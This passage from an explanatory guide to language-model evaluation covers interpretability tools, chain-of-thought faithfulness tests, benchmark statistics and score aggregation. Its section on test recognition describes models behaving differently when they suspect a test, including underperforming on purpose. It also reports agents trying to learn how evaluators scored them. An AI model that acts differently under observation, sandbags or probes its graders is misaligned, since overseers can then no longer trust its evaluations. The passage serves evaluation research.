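| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, with more tool calls, and with all 4,433 claims, including the vague or confounded ones they had filtered out.

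The observers did use the tools' output, but it hurt their predictions about as often as it helped. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

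Descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true claims came with a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Similar tools have clearly helped auditors find behaviours that researchers implanted by fine-tuning, such as a hidden objective or a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the prompt contains the cause. Narrow fine-tuning adds a concept that nothing in the prompt accounts for, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, as the parameter names were in Gemma's case, so the observer can already see it and needs to know whether it affected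 the behaviour. This account fits the missing causal statements, but giving the same observers both kinds of behaviour in the same format would test it more firmly.

The result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment that the observer is supposed to predict. Evaluators who can edit the prompt don't need a tool for these claims. The finding matters more for questions that editing the prompt can't cleanly settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. For those questions, success on implanted behaviours is not enough reason to trust the tools.

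The models' own explanations didn't help five observers on these conversations either, whether they came from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, although they had helped on tables. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain this. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same data, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, which is a reason for caution about privileged access.

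### Hints, altered steps and information flow

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers want to monitor it for signs of trouble. Monitoring works only if the reasoning reflects what led to the answer. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies. In its reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 replies.

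Researchers have several other ways to test written reasoning.

| Test | What evaluators do | What they expect of faithful reasoning | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" | It mentions the hint if the hint changed the answer | Newer models often resist hints |
| Early answer | Stop the reasoning partway | The answer changes | An easy question may not need written steps |
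| Added mistake | Corrupt a step and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model may notice and correct the mistake |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | As for an early answer |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The rewording may alter the meaning |
| Unlearning | Change the weights so that the model loses the knowledge in one step | The answer changes | The change may damage other knowledge |

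A hint test also needs items on which the hint made no difference, because without them an explainer that always cites the hint would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain verdicts that other models had given on personal disputes after a user stated an opinion. Opus attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, so for each model it was right on all 150 items where the opinion had changed the verdict and wrong on all 150 where it hadn't.

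Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a test that needs no planted hint. They ask whether information reaches the answer $A$ through the written reasoning $C$ or directly from the prompt $P$. Faithful reasoning should have three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** an outside model that sees only the reasoning is fairly certain of the answer.
- **Completeness:** hiding the prompt while the model answers makes little difference, because the reasoning contains what matters.
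- **Necessity:** hiding the reasoning makes a large difference.

They measure the last two by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after hiding something:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose a model gives the answer 84 a probability of 0.90 in Rosa's problem, 0.88 when evaluators hide the prompt, and 0.50 when they hide the reasoning. If all other answers are grouped together, the divergence is 0.002 with the prompt hidden and 0.37 with the reasoning hidden, so the answer depends mainly on the written reasoning. A second version of these measures uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt tokens and to the reasoning tokens.

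Two studies from May 2026 show that such measures can disagree. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures also favoured Qwen, but the necessity divergence favoured DeepSeek, possibly because the hint remains visible when evaluators hide the reasoning. A model that follows the hint can then give the same answer whether or not it acknowledged the hint. The completeness divergence had another fault, since its value on a code-repair model depended heavily on how certain the model already was. The other measures' agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time.

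Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to write reasoning that scored well on one faithfulness test, then measured their scores on the others. If the tests measured a single property, training on one should improve scores on the rest. Among the early-answer, added-mistake, filler and paraphrase tests, training on one was followed by a higher score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, compared with about 36 expected if scores were equally likely to rise or not.

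Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because models score well on the paraphrase test when their answers stay the same, but on the other three tests when their answers change. Training on the unlearning test generalised better, improving scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. A suite should therefore report each test's result, such as the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint, rather than a general score for "faithfulness".

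### Choosing the inputs, observers and baselines

The homework company might test a model's explanations as follows:

1. **Check that the answers are stable.** Ask each question several times and record the most common answer. Otherwise, random variation will look like an unfaithful explanation.
2. **Change one or two details of real homework problems.** Larger changes test what else the observer knows about the model, and automatic edits can produce problems that make no sense. Changing only one detail every time would miss cases where two details matter together.
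3. **Include changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't.** Aim for the model's answer to change in about half of the pairs. If it nearly always changes, an explanation that blames everything will score well.
4. **Use several observers from outside the model's family.** A weak observer can make an explanation look more useful than it is, and a related one may favour its style. Require a prediction every time, and have some teachers make predictions as a check.
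5. **Compare with more than the missing explanation.** Also score the simple rule that the answer never changes, and an explanation by another model that gave the same answer. The first reveals whether the observers are doing anything useful, and the second how much of the gain is specific to the model.
6. **Report the failures separately.** Give the share of explanations that turned correct predictions into wrong ones, because a good average can hide them.

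Suppose the model's answer changes in exactly half of the pairs, so the simple rule scores 0.50. Observers score 0.70 without an explanation, 0.77 with another model's explanation and 0.79 with the model's own. The normalized gain is 0.30 for the model's own explanation and 0.23 for the other model's. The company could report that the explanations help people predict the model, but that any competent model's explanation of the same answer would have provided more than three-quarters of that help.

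## Running the suite and judging differences between models

Two teams can give the same items to the same model and get different scores, because a score also depends on the prompt, the settings, the software that runs the model and the rule for reading its answers. Evaluators therefore have to fix these details before a run and publish them with the results. They can then ask whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce.

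### What to fix and publish

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, covers most of what evaluators should record. The table adds a row for measures that use a model's internals.

| Part of the run | What to fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, company serving it, date, whether safeguards are on |
| Prompt | Full text, including worked examples and the system message (standing instructions before the user's text) |
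| Generation | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, longest permitted answer |
| Tools | Tools and the software that runs them, memory, time limits, internet access |
| Attempts | Number per item and how they combine into one score |
| Scoring | Rule for extracting answers, judge model and its prompt, treatment of errors and refusals |
| Internal measures | Layer, token, code version, random seeds |
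| Cost | Tokens, money and time per item |

Some of these details matter more than they seem to. Chat models are designed for text in a particular format, and Open Evals warns that many perform terribly without it. It also advises removing a model's written reasoning before the scoring software looks for the answer.

The ranking of two models can depend on how many attempts they get at each item and how many of those attempts must succeed. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each item on any attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of items and never solves the rest. With four attempts per item, the first model succeeds at least once on 94% of items and the second on 60%. If all four attempts must succeed, the figures are 6% and 60%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) derives a condition under which the models' order reverses between these two ways of counting.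 The homework company needs a right answer every time, so it should report the average score and the share of items that a model always gets right.

Evaluators often adjust a prompt until a model performs well. They need separate items for this, because tuning a prompt on the test items inflates the score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 300 items, that leaves only 60 to 90 for comparing models, so the company would do better to write a small extra set for tuning. Scoring rules should be the same for every model. Prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but then the company has to do a similar amount of prompt tuning for each model.

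### How much prompts and answer extraction matter

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the text of well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers. They added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant phrases, or had a model reword the question. For each of four kinds of change, they recorded the drop in accuracy caused by the most harmful version. The drop averaged 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B across the four kinds of change and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and similar damage to words hurt every model, while rewording had little effect on most of them.

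A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a new order. Each test also ran only once, so some swaps were probably due to chance. Still, the average correlation between the old and new rankings fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the researchers put quotation marks or blank lines around a prompt that had no worked examples.

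Other studies find smaller effects when evaluators choose among sensible prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much. For models that reason before answering, the choice between two clear instructions probably matters little. Evaluators should still run two or three wordings and report the range, especially when they compare small models or ask for an immediate answer.

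A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* notes. This matters for the internal analyses in earlier sections, which are often attempts to explain one answer to one prompt.

The rule for extracting answers can affect scores more than the prompt does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, and three programs scored the same saved text. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, requiring a number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and looking for phrases or equals signs gave 54.6%. In *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), 22 models scored between 2 and 13 points higher under an older, looser rule than under a strict one, 5.6 points on average. The gain differed between models, so the rule could also change their ranking. Reading a sample of the replies that the software marked wrong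 is an easy way to find extraction errors.

### The software around the model

When a model works as an agent, a program called a harness (or scaffold) gives it instructions and tools, passes back the results and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. In the same study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of these gaps come from poor installation.

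Whether the harness changes which model ranks first depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order under three harnesses on AI research tasks. A company choosing a finished product can test each model in the harness it will use. Anyone making a claim about the models themselves should test them in several harnesses and repeat runs with nothing changed, because a gap between harnesses means little if repeated runs differ by as much.

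More memory and processing power can also raise an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different limits on these resources. Strict limits caused 5.8% of tasks to crash. Relaxing the limits to three times the recommended resources prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With no limits, the score was 6 points higher than with strict limits, because the agent could install large software packages and run heavier tests. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups match.

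Results on even a plain question-and-answer test depend on which company serves the model. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that every model's results varied between them. Some providers cut replies short or rejected requests because of traffic limits. Another never received the setting for reasoning effort, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. The homework company should count failed requests separately from wrong answers, and compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores before paying for the full run.

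### Is the difference larger than chance?

On the first section's 100 recall items, model A scored 80% and model B 70%. Suppose the company expands the set to 300 items and the scores stay the same. These items are a sample of the questions it could have asked, and another sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the size of that variation. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent items marked right or wrong,

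$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 2.3 points for A and 2.6 for B. If each model had answered its own separate sample, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{300}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so A leads by 10 points, give or take 6.9.

A and B answered the same items, though, and both tend to fail the hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models item by item, which removes the variation they share. Suppose their answers divide as follows.

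| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 192 | 48 |
| A wrong | 18 | 42 |

Only the 66 items on which the models disagree affect the difference. If A alone is right on a share $a$ of the items and B alone on a share $b$, the paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.06 - 0.10^2}{300}} = 0.026$$

The margin falls from 6.9 to 5.2 points without any further testing. On the original 100 items, the same pattern of answers would have given a paired margin of 9.0 points, so A's lead of 10 points would only just have exceeded it.

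The instruction-following scores, 70% for A and 68% for B, don't show which model is better. Even with 300 items, if only A is right on 12% and only B on 10%, the difference is 2 points, plus or minus 5.3. The data are consistent with anything from a 7-point lead for A to a 3-point lead for B, so they don't show that the models are equal either. At this rate of disagreement, the company would need about 4,300 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and it may reasonably decide that so small a difference isn't worth the expense.

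NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions like them. The margins above are for accuracy on the wider range. For accuracy on the fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the models' answers. Two models can therefore differ clearly on one benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions. The company cares about homework it hasn't seen, so it needs the wider margin.

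Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

### Related items, repeated answers and many comparisons

The formulas above assume that each item provides separate evidence. If the 300 recall items are really 100 facts with three wordings each, a model that misses a fact in one wording will often miss it in the others. For groups of $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of

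$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.5 within each fact, the factor is √2, and the paired margin rises from 5.2 to 7.3 points. Miller found large effects of this kind in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one. Evaluators can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of their data, but they should draw whole questions with all their rewordings, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That paper's method also includes comparing two runs of the same model as if they were different models. If such comparisons often show a significant difference, the analysis is at fault.

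Asking each question several times reduces the part of the error that comes from random answers. If $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance due to the choice of items, $V_{\text{answers}}$ the variance between answers to the same item, and $K$ the number of answers per item,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Sampling four answers per item instead of one halves the squared standard error. Doubling the number of items, with one answer each, has the same effect and needs half as many calls to the model, so new items are the better choice if the company can write them. Four answers to the same item form a group, so they don't count as four separate items.

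Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is a poor substitute for having the model answer each item several times. A model that gets an item right 60% of the time may get it right every time at a lower temperature, which changes the score being measured. NAAIMES adds that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests.

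When a judge model marks the answers, the choice of judge adds error that more test items don't reduce. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. In the study's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so a published margin of error of 2 points should have been about 4 to 7 points. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

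Comparing many models also produces false discoveries. Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing three capabilities takes 135 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce about seven significant differences. Holm's method limits this risk by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest and applying the strictest threshold to the smallest. With three comparisons, the thresholds are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.0002, 0.03 and 0.46, only the first difference is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired items, groups and many comparisons. Internal measures need the same care, since even repeated scores of one sparse autoencoder can vary.

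### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that evaluators can no longer tell them apart. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks last only months and very good ones a year or two. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8% in the benchmark's early 2025 paper to 74.2%, with tools, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That test may still have room to separate models, depending on how many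 of its questions have correct answers in the key.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They compare the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$ with the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation.

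That count depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. For a 400-item test on which the top five models score from 95% to 92%, their formula gives a standard error of 7.8 points and an $S$ of 0.86, while the ordinary formula gives 1.7 points and 0.05. When the researchers switched formulas, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones. It can also be high when all the models do badly, so evaluators have to check the models' scores too.

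The study found more saturation in older benchmarks and less in larger ones. The age trend was weak on its own, and the effect of size arises partly because the saturation formula includes the number of items. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample had only four private tests, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Keeping a test private can prevent contamination, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task, and saturation may mean that they have mastered it.

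### Adding, replacing and retiring items

Evaluators should decide before a suite's first run what will lead them to change it. The homework company might use these rules.

| What the results show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The best models pass nearly every item in a cell | Keep a few to catch lost skills and add harder items if the intended use needs them |
| The best models are too close to separate but far below the ceiling | Add items or repeated answers, since the test may be too imprecise |
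| Weak models pass an item that strong ones fail | Check the answer key, then correct or remove the item |
| A model reproduces an item, or the item appears online | Replace it with one of similar demands |
| Pupils' real homework has changed | Redraw the grid and retire items that no longer fit |

Scores from before and after a change to a benchmark aren't directly comparable. For example, 40% of the problems in the first version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors, so a perfect model could have scored only about 60%. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks, it rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%, which turns 5% into about 8%. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI counts only the new one.

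The simplest way to link two versions is to run several of the same models on both. But developers eventually withdraw closed models, so evaluators should save every answer and carry some unchanged items into the new version. Item response theory can use these shared items to place both versions on one scale. If the shared items' average difficulty is 0.2 in the old analysis and −0.3 in the new one, the new scale's zero must be 0.5 higher, because the items haven't changed. Adding 0.5 to each new ability makes it comparable with the old ones, provided that the units are the same size. The shared items should cover every cell and stay private. If newer models have seen them in training, the items will seem easier than they are, and the correction will overstate the newer models' abilities. If only a few models have answered the items, the difficulty estimates are unreliable, and the company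 should just rerun its current models on the new version.

### Models that recognise a test

A well-run test can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The model might follow safety rules more carefully, perform badly on purpose, or take risks because it treats the situation as a simulation.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. Each model read 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, then answered up to five questions about them, such as whether the exchange served a real need or an assessment. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of record apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

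Some of that success may come from the choice of records. In one experiment, every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use. Which model wrote a record accounted for 11.25% of the variance in ratings, when ideally it would account for none. The wording of the questions also mattered, and a fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, but this holds only if the models answer honestly.

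Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour. The best evidence that recognition can affect behaviour comes from experiments cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered activations linked to test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Probe results alone are weaker evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7, but Noël showed that such a probe may be detecting the format of the questions.

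A model's written reasoning only sometimes shows that it has noticed it is being tested. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later on. Models that don't reason in writing mention it less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice. Evaluators should therefore report any such remarks without assuming that a model that makes none is unaware of the test.

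For the homework checker, a model recognizing that it is being tested is probably a small problem in arithmetic and a larger one in instruction following, where the model might obey the rule about giving hints more strictly in an obvious test. The company can put the same requests in two forms, one like an exam and one copied from real pupils' messages, and compare how often the model gives away the answer. If the rates differ, the realistic form is the better guide to how the model will behave in class, though the difference could also come from the wording. With open weights, researchers can suppress the activations linked to recognizing a test and see whether behaviour changes, suppressing random directions as a control.

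METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents have also tried to find out how evaluators were scoring them. Answer keys and scoring code therefore belong on separate systems that the agent under test cannot reach.

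## Reporting one score or several

Once evaluators have a score and a margin of error for each capability, they have to decide whether to combine the scores. A leaderboard needs one number per model to rank them, and a company has to settle on one model. But combining scores means deciding how much each capability counts, and that decision can determine which model comes first.

### The weights decide a close contest

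On recall, arithmetic and instruction following, model A scores 80%, 60% and 70%, and model B scores 70%, 75% and 68%. With equal weights, B leads by 71.0 to 70.0. If recall counts double, A leads by 72.5 to 70.75. In general, the combined score is

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3$$

where the weights $w$ add up to 1. If arithmetic and instruction following share the remaining weight equally, A goes ahead as soon as recall's weight passes 39%, which isn't far from the 33% of an equal split.

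Equal weights are still a choice. A designer who adds another recall benchmark and averages all the benchmarks has doubled recall's weight, perhaps without meaning to. The spread of scores also affects how much each benchmark counts. Suppose that across all the models tested, the standard deviation is 5 points for recall, 20 for arithmetic and 10 for instruction following. A's 10-point lead on recall is then 2 standard deviations, B's 15-point lead on arithmetic is only 0.75, and A's lead on instruction following is 0.2. Averaging these standardised differences puts A ahead by about 0.5, although the plain average favours B. Evaluators often have to standardise, because it makes no sense to average a percentage with a chess-style Elo rating. They should say when they have done so, because adding new models to the comparison changes the standard deviations and therefore the weights.

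### Averages, ranks, minimum scores and profiles

The table gives four summaries of the same six scores.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Ahead | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.0 | B | Uses in which strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A | A rough ordering of many models when the scores have different units |
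| Lowest score | 60 | 68 | B | Jobs that one weak capability can spoil |
| Profile | 80, 60, 70 | 70, 75, 68 | Neither | Choosing a model for a particular job, or deciding what to improve |

Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so A's 2-point lead on instruction following counts as much as B's 15-point lead on arithmetic. The order of A and B can also change even if their scores don't. Suppose two more models join, both scoring between A and B on arithmetic and below them on everything else. A falls to fourth on arithmetic, its average rank becomes 2.0, and B leads with 1.67.

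The lowest score makes sense for tasks that need several capabilities at once, because the weakest one tends to limit performance. However, using it assumes that 60% on one set of items is equal to 60% on another. If the designers replaced a few hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, A's lowest score would rise without any change in the model. Setting a pass mark for each capability, based on what the job requires, and comparing averages only among models that pass them all is usually better.

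### What factor analysis does

The weights matter less if all the benchmarks measure much the same thing, because most choices will then give similar rankings. Researchers often check this with factor analysis. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and suppose that each standardised score $z_j$ is a mixture of a few hidden quantities, called factors, and a remainder $\varepsilon_j$ that belongs to that benchmark alone:

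$$z_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_j$$

The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. If only one factor exists and two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations, but it doesn't show what a factor is. A factor that affects every benchmark could be a general ability, but it could also reflect model size or improvements in training that help with everything.

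Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, but it doesn't separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Suppose three benchmarks all have correlations of 0.64 with one another. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 explains all the variance they share, which is 64% of the total. The first principal component accounts for 76%, because it also includes some of each benchmark's own variance, and that may include errors. Kearns points out that if one benchmark's answer format lowers certain models' scores, factor analysis can assign the effect to the part specific to that benchmark, while a principal component includes some of it. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

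### Twelve benchmarks, mostly one dimension

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies both methods to a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the twelve are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional tasks, command-line work and banking procedures. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

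One dimension clearly dominates Zhu's benchmark data whichever figure is used, but its exact share depends on the method. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers in a table of the same size, to decide how many factors to keep, and it supported only one. A single factor accounts for 100% of the shared variance by definition, so Zhu calculated the 74.5% from a three-factor version that no rule had selected. Using ranks, transforming the scores or keeping one configuration per model gave shares between 90.2% and 94.5%. The first principal component, which doesn't depend on the number of factors, accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

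That dimension is closely linked to time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). When Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Newer models are better, so this isn't a fault in the benchmarks. But when models were released many months apart, a buyer learns little more from their ranking than which ones are newer. Comparing models from the same period is more informative.

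### No economic factor, but better predictions

Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. One was a structural test for a separate economic factor after adjusting for release date. It found none, because parallel analysis again supported a single factor. In the three-factor version, the four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor, but so did a hard coding test and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. AA-Omniscience had a loading of 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for that factor.

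A test predicted scores on each of twelve economic benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

These results are compatible because a dimension can be too small to count as a factor and still improve a forecast. Parallel analysis compares each dimension's eigenvalue, the variance it accounts for in units of one benchmark, with what random data of the same size could produce. The first dimension had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of a total of 12. The second had 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce. A dimension that accounts for less variance than one benchmark would fail this test, but it may still show that a model is a little better at, say, using tools than its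 average score suggests.

The tests also covered different things. Using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the four economic ones. The result is therefore evidence that one number doesn't fully summarise the twelve benchmarks, but not that it misses economic skill in particular. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks together, which would have tested this better.

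The improvement appeared with two linear prediction methods but reversed with two based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. The sample contains only the 96 configurations on which someone had run the economic benchmarks, so it may not represent models in general. A few configurations are the same model at different settings, but keeping only the 89 distinct models gave almost the same improvement, 0.038.

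Whether one factor dominates also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, also taken from Artificial Analysis. They then gave models a visual test adapted from human intelligence testing, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a designer who wants to test an unusual capability shouldn't assume that the general factor covers it.

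### Does a correlation of 0.965 mean two abilities?

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) draw the much stronger conclusion that MMLU's total score combines separable abilities and mainly measures the retrieval of facts, not reasoning. They analysed 1,000 open-weight models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU items and estimated two abilities for each model, one for STEM subjects and one for the rest. The correlation between the two was 0.965.

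The correlation between the two abilities, 0.965, is reliably below 1, but the difference is small, and the abilities share 93% of their variance. A simpler method gave a correlation of 0.977, with an interval of 0.974 to 0.980. When Paquin and Jain hid 703,696 answers and predicted them, using two abilities instead of one improved the total log-likelihood by 243.6. This improvement is statistically clear, but averaged over all the answers, it is like raising a typical predicted probability from 0.7000 to 0.7002.

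Paquin and Jain's most practical result is that 22% of the 50 models with the highest total scores were not in the top 50 for STEM. When they ranked the models on random sets of as many items as STEM has, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out, and when they used random groups of 19 whole subjects, 22.4% did. The 19 STEM subjects were therefore no more unusual than a random group of the same number. Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% isn't independent evidence of separate abilities, and treat it as a disadvantage for anyone who chooses a model by its total score.

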